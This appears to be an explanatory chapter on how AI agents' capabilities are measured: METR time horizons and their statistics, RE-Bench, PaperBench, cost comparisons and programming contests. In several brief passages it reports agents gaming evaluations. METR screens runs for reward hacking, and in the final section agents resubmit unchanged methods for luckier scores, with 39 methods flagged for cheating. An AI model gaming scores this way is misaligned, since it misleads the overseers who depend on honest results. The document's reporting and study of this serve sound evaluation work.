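METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, March 2025), using a suite of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced it with a suite of 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, 66 are very short tasks, and five are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, which the next section describes. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes.

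To find out how long a task takes, METR hires people to do it. They are professionals in the relevant field with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task.

The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For n successful times t_1, …, t_n, that is

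t = (t_1 × t_2 × … × t_n)^(1/n).

In this average, someone who takes twice as long as usual cancels out someone who takes half as long. The average excludes failed attempts. If one engineer finishes a task in one hour, a second finishes in four, and a third gives up after six, the recorded human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

Many tasks have no usable human times, because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. For these, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the suite relies on such estimates. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, so the figures for the strongest agents depend heavily on the estimates for the other 26.

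To test an agent, METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the model and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent six to eight times on each test task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking before METR accepts the scores.

The scaffold seems to matter less here than in the coding tests described earlier. When METR moved its original tasks from its own testing software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, the horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Both changes were well within the margin of error.

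### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task with human time t:

logit p = α − β log₂ t, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and it can take any value, which makes it convenient to fit with a straight line. The number α measures the model's overall capability, and β measures how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

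The 50% horizon is the t at which logit p = 0, so α = β log₂ t and

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Setting α − β log₂ t equal to 1.386 gives

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β) = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β).

A steep curve (large β) puts the two horizons close together, and a shallow one puts them far apart.

METR chooses α and β to make the observed results as likely as possible. If the agent passes a share S_i of its runs on task i, the fit maximizes

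Σ w_i [S_i ln p_i + (1 − S_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

The weight w_i is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that twenty similar tasks don't count as twenty independent tests. METR estimates the margin of error by repeating the fit on many random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

For example, METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14 hours 30 minutes (870 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes (63 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 50% horizon is 13.8 times the 80% horizon, or 3.79 doublings, so β = 1.386 / 3.79 ≈ 0.366. With t in minutes, α = 0.366 × log₂ 870 ≈ 3.57. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.366) ≈ 0.69. The curve predicts about 90% success on 15-minute tasks, 58% on eight-hour tasks and 41% on 29-hour tasks.

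In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure and lowered the 50% figure to 11 hours 59 minutes. The procedure included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve shallower than the data warranted. Most of the tasks are short ones that a strong model usually passes, so few data points constrain its curve at long task lengths. Flattening the curve then moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

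### The gap between 50% and 80%

The previous section calculated how long a task an agent can complete if every step carries the same chance of a fatal error. The equivalent for working time is a constant failure rate of λ per hour, which makes the chance of completing a t-hour task p = e^(−λt). The 50% horizon is then 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, or 32% as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was less than a quarter of that.

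One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a model. METR says that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As tasks get longer, the average success rate over such a mix falls quickly at first, because the agent starts failing the hard tasks, and then slowly. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every two hours of task length for half of all tasks, and with every 50 hours for the other half. Its average success rate drops to 80% at about 1.4 hours but doesn't reach 50% until about 6.9 hours. The ratio between these horizons is about five, although within each half of the tasks it is about three, as in the constant-rate formula.

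An agent that is "80% reliable at one hour" may almost always succeed at some kinds of one-hour work and almost always fail at others. Running it again will not help with the second kind.

The other reason is that a few failures on very short tasks make the whole fitted curve shallower. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on such tasks, but models occasionally fail ones that should be trivial. A research note that METR published in March 2026 tested how much this matters by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. With a constant failure rate, a nine-hour 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, so a handful of failures on very short tasks seems to explain much of the gap.

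Better performance can produce a lower score because two parameters have to describe the whole curve, so a result at one end changes the prediction at the other. In an earlier note from January, METR (2026) describes a similar case, in which improvement on the hardest tasks lowers the 80% horizon. METR adds that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought, to check whether the main result was robust. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would be even more sensitive to a few broken ones.

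### Results since March 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best available model had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's summary of the paper reported that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR took this to mean that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

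By the end of 2025, the suite had few tasks left that models could not do. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or a task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the 50% horizons before and after, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

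| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The models were the same in both columns, but changing the tasks moved GPT-5's time horizon by more than an hour. This suggests that any one figure is only a rough estimate.

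The new suite also lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so the growth looks faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. For all models since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, about 7-fold at 131 days, and about 17-fold at 89 days. The choice of starting year affects the forecast more than the choice of suite does.

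A forum post on these results, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending, because a company can go from spending almost nothing on RL to spending a great deal only once. This reasoning would fit the timing argument in the previous section, and it has the same weakness.

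Opus 4.6 then came close to the limit of what the suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for the model's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was much too low and guessed that the true horizon for such tasks would pass 100 hours by December.

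Cotra relies less on the fitted curve than on a count of solved tasks. The suite had 19 software-engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. As of early 2026, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The count is easier to interpret than the horizon because it involves no extrapolation, though it still depends on estimates of how long people would take.

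In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. A result above 16 hours shows that a model's horizon exceeds what the suite can reliably measure, but not by how much. In November METR reported on a second suite of longer tasks, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

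Measuring how long people take on longer tasks is expensive. Timing four professionals on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and if only half of them succeed, the human time is based on only two people. Estimating the time costs almost nothing, so estimates become more common as tasks get longer. The uncertainty about human time is therefore greatest for the longest tasks, where claims of superhuman performance are most likely.

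### How much the analysis matters

METR's March 2026 note also asked how far recent horizons would move under other reasonable choices. The table summarizes its results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different set of similar tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not stated separately |
| A different curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
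| Private tasks only | 5–10% either way for most models, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| No task longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Smaller |
| Correction for noisy human times | Down about 30%, possibly 0–60% | Up about 20%, possibly 0–50% |

The curves included one with the same slope for every model, one that assumes some failures on even the easiest tasks, one from survival analysis that treats failure like a death, and several that follow the data without a fixed formula. The author left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. The curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's standard method gives each model its own slope, and the extra flexibility apparently fits more noise than real difference between models.

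The third row shows how much a few tasks can change the horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and almost all of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and the note's author considers the high scores legitimate because the model is generally good at that kind of optimization problem. If the scores are legitimate, the lower figure is no more correct than the higher one, and the horizon depends on whether the suite includes a type of task that suits the model.

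Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, but nearly all the results stay within METR's published intervals. The note concludes that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of statistics.

### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each human time as exact. The March note estimated the error in these times from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual times fell within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and the same share of estimated times fell within a factor of four. So a task that METR estimates at 16 hours could easily take a person four.

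Errors of this size probably make the horizons of models near the top of the suite too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Suppose ten tasks really take eight hours each, but their estimates range from three hours to 24. The suite will list some of them among its longest, and a model that solves those will seem to have done 20-hour work.

To estimate how much too high the horizons were, the author added artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, but the method extrapolates beyond the available data, and the author could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. As a cruder check, the author set every human time above eight hours to exactly eight. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly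 inflated time estimates cannot fully explain the long horizons.

A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty about human times through to the horizons and doubling times, which widened the intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. In the earlier example, the third engineer's six hours without success are evidence that the task is harder than a two-hour task, so an agent that solves it should be credited with a longer one. Ignoring failed attempts therefore biases the horizons downward, by about as much as noise biases them upward.

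If METR's human times were all too long or too short by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because it depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every task really takes c times as long as METR recorded, every horizon is also c times as long, and the ratios stay the same.

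The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the true time is proportional to t^γ, where t is the recorded time and γ is slightly above 1. Each horizon is then raised to the power γ, up to a constant, and the doubling time is divided by γ. With γ = 1.2, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 109. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if the strongest people were given the hardest tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than an average professional would need, and the horizons would have been growing faster than METR reports. METR's published data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

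Evidence from other tasks also supports METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow more than its estimates of how long they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. Horizons on that benchmark double every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, which is close to METR's 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. But the estimated horizon is 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for the original GPT-4, compared with about four minutes on METR's tasks. METR's own work in other fields found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Anyone claiming that "agents can do 12-hour tasks" therefore needs to specify which tasks.

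### Equal ratios, unequal difficulty

A doubling time treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, so that going from three minutes to six counts the same as going from three hours to six. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 models. In place of METR's straight line they used

logit p = α − β f(log₂ t),

where f is a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level, and all models share it. A second version also allows tasks of the same human time to differ in difficulty. The shape of f shows how difficulty for a model changes with human time. If METR's assumption held everywhere, f would be a straight line.

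The curve relating human working time to difficulty for models is close to straight for most of the range, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. In that flat stretch, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for a model. The statisticians conclude that raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

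Much of the early growth crossed this flat region. The horizon doubled about four times between GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and three of those doublings were below 30 minutes. The growth from 2023 to early 2025 therefore probably overstates how much more capable the models became. The later growth doesn't have this problem because it was all above the flat region. The horizon doubled 2.4 times, or about once every four months, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, nine months later. Both horizons have wide intervals, but they show no sign that growth slowed once the tasks became harder.

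Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Fitting a model's horizon does not use its release date, so the trend is an observation rather than a product of the method. But they question what the trend means, and they warn that a suite extended to longer tasks could contain other flat or steep regions that nobody has found yet.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI has equal units in the way that temperature does, where each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. On that view, one cannot say whether AI "capability" is growing exponentially, because the answer depends on the scale. This is a good reason not to read the horizon as a measure of general intelligence. But human time is still useful to anyone deciding what work to give an agent. Under every analysis above, models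 now complete tasks that take people hours, up from minutes in 2023.

### Why a long horizon is not a superhuman result

A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates those human times, so the horizon does not measure how often people succeed at the same tasks.

An agent's time horizon alone doesn't show whether it outperforms professionals. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would be far less reliable than professionals if they completed 95% of 12-hour tasks, but clearly better if they completed 30%. Telling which case applies would require the human success rate at each task length, with everyone's failures counted and a rule for how long people must keep trying.

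*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing agents with people's success rates at each task length instead of with a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. People also become less reliable on longer tasks, so an agent could outperform them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The analysis therefore suggests that METR's figures probably understate how quickly agents are approaching human level. It estimates that agents overtake people in early 2026 using one set of human baselines and in late 2026 using a stronger set, but it does not treat METR's human data as good enough for an accurate prediction. The length of an agent's horizon alone doesn't show whether the agent is above or below human level.

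The timed professionals were also new to each project and were not the best people available for it. The agent was new to the task too, so the comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence about whether an employer would get better results from an agent than from an experienced employee. METR's tasks are also less messy than most paid work, with clear instructions and results scored by a computer, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

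A time horizon also doesn't show that an agent is faster or cheaper than people at equal quality, because it leaves out the agent's running time and cost, and the time people spend checking its work.

The most suggestive cases are the tasks that no timed person completed. METR keeps these tasks in the suite and estimates how long they would take a human. An agent that solves one has done something that the people who tried did not, but those people may have been few, may have stopped early to save time, or may have lacked one piece of knowledge that a different specialist would have had. Such a success counts the same in the time-horizon calculation as a pass on any other task of the same estimated length.

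Cotra describes a further problem that would arise with horizons of weeks or months. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, and an eight-hour job divides a little better. A month-long software project usually divides quite well, and a project of several years almost always should. Cotra suspects that many such projects are really collections of shorter tasks.

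If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might need only good records and a manager to do a year of it, and its horizon on large projects would rise sharply without any new skill at sustained work. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding could itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would. A 1,000-hour project that 25 people can finish in a week would then count as a one-week task, while a proof that takes a mathematician a year of unbroken thought would still count as a year.

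## People and agents given the same task and the same time

A time horizon doesn't measure how often people complete the same tasks, but a few trials test both people and agents. Both get the same problem and comparable time, and are scored the same way. The score is usually on a scale, such as how fast a program runs, so researchers can plot how each side's results improve with more time or money. An agent can be ahead of people at one budget and behind them at another.

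### RE-Bench and its 71 expert attempts

METR released RE-Bench, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, in November 2024. Its seven small research problems in machine learning include optimizing GPU kernels (programs that run on graphics processors) and fine-tuning language models, as METR's Neev Parikh discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, and a much better one by the task's author, which scores 1.

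METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the task author's solution in 24%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the experts were told to get the highest score they could and were allowed to use AI tools. The human scores therefore reflect some help from the language models of 2024.

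With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had results while the experts were still learning unfamiliar code. After that, the agents improved slowly while the experts continued to make progress.

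The agents of 2024 were already superhuman at two hours, in the sense that they beat hired professionals given the same time. The eight-hour result shows that this was a poor guide to their performance on longer work.

### One long attempt or many short ones

The human result for 32 hours is the best of several eight-hour attempts by different experts, none of whom worked on a problem for the full 32 hours. The agents' time could also be divided into separate runs, with only the best one counting, and how the time is divided can determine whether people or agents score higher.

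Suppose a run of h hours reaches some target score with probability q(h). If a budget of T hours is split into k independent runs, the chance that at least one of them reaches the target is

1 − (1 − q(T/k))^k.

This is pass@k with the total time held fixed. If a run that hasn't yet hit the target is equally likely to hit it in each minute, then q(h) = 1 − e^(−λh) and the formula gives 1 − e^(−λT) for every k, so splitting the time makes no difference. Splitting helps an agent that tends to get stuck after a promising start, but hurts one that builds on its earlier work.

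For example, an agent with eight hours might reach a modest target in 10% of half-hour runs and 60% of eight-hour runs. At least one of sixteen independent half-hour runs would succeed 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81% of the time, so the agent should restart often. On a harder target that needs at least five hours of accumulated work, the agent might succeed in 20% of eight-hour runs, but sixteen half-hour runs would never reach it. A test made up of modest targets will therefore overstate the ability of an agent that restarts and be a poor measure of long-horizon work.

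Four experts with eight hours each may do better than one expert with 32 hours, because one of the four may happen to have the right idea early. They may also do worse, because all four spend their first two hours reading the same code. RE-Bench doesn't distinguish these cases, so its human curve beyond eight hours shows the benefit of adding people, which may differ from the benefit of giving one person more time.

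METR (2026), in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, adds that a score taken partway through a long run is not the same as the score from a short one, because someone who expects to work for a week will start differently from someone who expects to work for a day. Ideally, people and agents would know their budget and the scoring rule in advance, though METR says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

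### Later models and the eight-hour mark

For its time-horizon measurements, METR turned each RE-Bench score into a pass or a fail. The pass mark, as Kwa and colleagues describe it, is the mean score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the problem. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists how often each model passed in the run logs that METR released:

| Model | Share of runs that passed |
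|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The first two models are from 2024, when the best agents came close to the experts at eight hours. These models' low pass rates are for single runs, so they can be consistent with that result. If every run had an independent 9% chance of passing, 16 runs would include at least one pass 78% of the time. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the restarts.

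Some of the human attempts scored zero, which lowers the mean that the agents had to beat. The tasks are also public, and the eight-hour limit applied only to the people, while the agents ran under METR's own limits on tokens and time. Even so, a 97% pass rate leaves little doubt that agents now do better on these seven problems than a typical hired expert does in a working day.

Counting the runs that beat the experts' eight-hour mean doesn't show whether agents have passed the experts at 32 hours, since a run that barely beats that mean counts the same as one that no expert could match. Some developers use harder comparisons. METR mentions that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with scores that a person reached after a specific time, such as 8 or 40 hours. But a single score at 40 hours doesn't show whether the person was still improving.

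Anthropic's own judgement suggests that the eight-hour mark is far below what human researchers can do. In its assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in automated AI research. Running a research programme includes choosing the problem and deciding what would count as progress, both of which are fixed in advance in RE-Bench.

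### Two days of reproducing a paper

PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a recent machine-learning paper from scratch. Its human trial was longer than RE-Bench's. The team compared people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning with OpenAI's o1 on three papers. The best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

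As in RE-Bench, the agent was ahead early on and the people overtook it, but the crossover came later, after about 24 hours. Reproducing a paper is closer to a long-horizon task than most tasks are, because an error in the data processing on the first day can spoil an experiment on the second.

The people were well qualified, and the task resembled their ordinary work. But the trial covered only three papers, and using the best of three attempts favors the people unless the agent's score was chosen the same way. The agent was too far behind for these weaknesses to change the result, so the trial gives no evidence that the models of early 2025 were superhuman in any sense.

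Later models have scored far higher on PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant that KLong's developers used, but those scores can't be compared with the 41.4%. Code-Dev doesn't run the code, which is where reproductions usually fail. To test whether a current agent beats the PhDs, researchers would have to run it on the same three papers under the full rubric, ideally alongside people who also had 2026's tools.

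### Equal time or equal cost

When an expert and an agent each get eight hours, the expert's time costs much more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid their human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running each agent. At those rates, eight hours cost $1,200 for a person and about $32 for an agent. An agent could run for about 300 hours on $1,200.

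The cost of running experiments narrows the gap in hourly cost between people and agents. If each hour of work by a person or an agent also uses c dollars' worth of computation, a person's hour costs (150 + c)/(4 + c) times as much as an agent's. That ratio is 37.5 when c is zero, but only 2.4 when c is $100. For research that needs a lot of computation, comparing people and agents at equal time is therefore nearly the same as comparing them at equal cost. An agent that runs many careless experiments can even cost more than a person who thinks first.

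METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, proposes putting everything in dollars. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) the score a person reaches. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still matches the person:

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time. Contributors had already cut the training time to under two minutes, so the easy improvements were gone. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that cutting the time by a further 1% took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

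METR then started six agents from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retimed their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the agents' expenditure horizons, the budgets beyond which people were the better buy, at between zero and $3,000. At METR's price for human work, $3,000 buys about 20 hours of a contributor's time, or a speed-up of 1.2%.

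These figures are rough. The estimated cost of human work relies on two people's recollections. If they left out failed ideas, people cost more than METR assumed and the true horizons are longer. METR's software also let the agents use four large GPU machines continuously, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a cheaper setup would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents had stopped finding improvements. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder pointed out. The results support calling the tested models "superhuman" only in the weakest sense, that they do equally good work for less money, and only for small improvements.

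An agent that outperforms a person on a $1,000 budget may gain little from a second $1,000. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. The agent can reach only the lower branches and clears them quickly, so a second copy finds nothing left to pick. A person is slower but has a ladder to reach the higher branches. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) makes the broader claim that current agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, there are few tasks that an agent can do only with a lot of time and money.

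If that is right, people should eventually overtake agents on any task with enough room for improvement. METR expects this pattern to end at some point, after which an agent would be ahead at every budget and would have no finite expenditure horizon.

### Live programming contests

Contests have better human competitors than any of these trials. The entrants are among the best in the world, they have prizes and reputations at stake, and none of them has seen the problem before. In AtCoder's heuristic contests, no program could find a perfect answer in reasonable time, so each contestant works continuously on one program to get the best answer they can. In algorithm contests, contestants solve several separate problems exactly.

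| Contest | People | Problems and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic contest, May 2025 | 1,000 | One problem | Sakana AI's agent 21st |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | 12 finalists | One problem, 10 hours | OpenAI's agent second |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 139 teams of three | 12 problems, 5 hours | OpenAI solved 12, best team 11, Google 10 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 804 | One problem, 4 hours | Sakana AI's agent first |
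| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic | Invited finalists | One problem, two days | OpenAI's agent first |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm | 12 finalists | Five problems, 7 hours | OpenAI's agent first, solving all five |

In the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, OpenAI's model worked unaided for ten hours under the same rules as the people, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the day but, as in RE-Bench, lost its lead as time went on. Near the end Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it and won with a score 9.5% higher, GovTech reported.

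heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that Dębiak, who used to work at OpenAI, had hardly slept during three days of competitions. Ten hours without a break tires people but not software, so the other finalists might have done better against the model in a contest spread over a normal working week. In the ten hours they had, the model beat all of these leading experts except Dębiak.

In 2026 the organizers chose a heuristic problem meant to suit people and spread the contest over two days. OpenAI won easily. Dębiak said it had "completely demolished human competitors", according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

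A year earlier the best person had caught up with the agent within ten hours, but this time two days were not enough. This is the clearest evidence that agents can now keep improving for as long as people do, at least on problems where they can measure their own progress. It also counts against a strict reading of Cunningham's claim, since two days gave people plenty of time to reach the higher branches. The agent beat some of the best people in the same time, which is a much stronger result than beating hired professionals. But if Dębiak is right that a few more days would have closed the gap, the result doesn't show that agents beat the best people at every time budget.

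Under the rules on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* page, contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and only their last valid one counted. AtCoder ranked these final submissions on new inputs, so nobody could win by submitting many programs and keeping the luckiest. The winner would receive 1,000,000 yen, with another 600,000 yen for a person who came first and beat the AI.

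A contestant can test thousands of variants privately between submissions, and OpenAI did not disclose how much computation its agent used for this. AtCoder closed submissions from 22:00 to 08:00, and if the agent kept running while the finalists slept, it had more working hours than they did. AtCoder set the problems and did the scoring, but OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years, which is a reason to want these details published.

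Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 using about $1,300 of computation. Four hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $600, so the agent won in the same time at about twice the cost. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes an earlier version, which came 21st in a contest in May 2025. The company credits the later win to running several frontier models at length during that contest. The scaffold and the computation therefore explain some of the improvement, and we can't tell from the result how much came from the models' RL training.

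Algorithm contests are less relevant to long tasks. The most prestigious one for university students is the ICPC World Finals, where teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the September 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. The winning student team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no student team solved.

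Both companies competed alongside the official contest and did not disclose how much computation they used. The students had to take turns at a keyboard, while a company could work on every problem at once. The 12 problems are independent, so five hours is the time for the whole set, not for any one task. The contest supports the claim that agents beat the best students in the same time on problems that take a good team well under an hour each.

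AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final had professional-level opponents and harder problems than the ICPC. OpenAI's agent solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that observers considered two of the problems exceptionally difficult. With more than an hour available for each, the problems require longer reasoning than the ICPC's, but each can still be solved separately.

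### Twenty-eight researchers and 150 tested methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave their agents a research task that had a fixed score, as contest problems do, but looks more like paid work. The agents had to retrain a small language model to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making it less capable. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it using about 30 minutes of GPU time, saw its score, and tried again. The agents could read one another's results.

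For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The team then implemented the 30 ideas it accepted, which covered seven of the faults.

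The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. They also cost far less. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960 in model fees, while the human ideas cost up to $1,200 each, or up to about $5,100 per fault.

However, the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it or seeing a score, while the agents tested about 150 methods per fault. If the agents worked at an even pace, they had tested about 20 methods by the time they beat the best of about four human ones.

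The scoring rule made this handicap worse. Each method's score is the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieves 50%, 40% and 30% scores (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3)^(1/3) ≈ 39%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the method scores zero. An agent that gets a zero can find which benchmark didn't improve and fix the problem in the next round, but a researcher has only one try. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general capability scored above zero.

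Whoever tries more often also benefits more from luck. If scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 150 equally good methods will on average appear about 2.6σ better than it is, and the best of four about 1σ. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The team flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods across all runs for cheating, 26 of them for this reason, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

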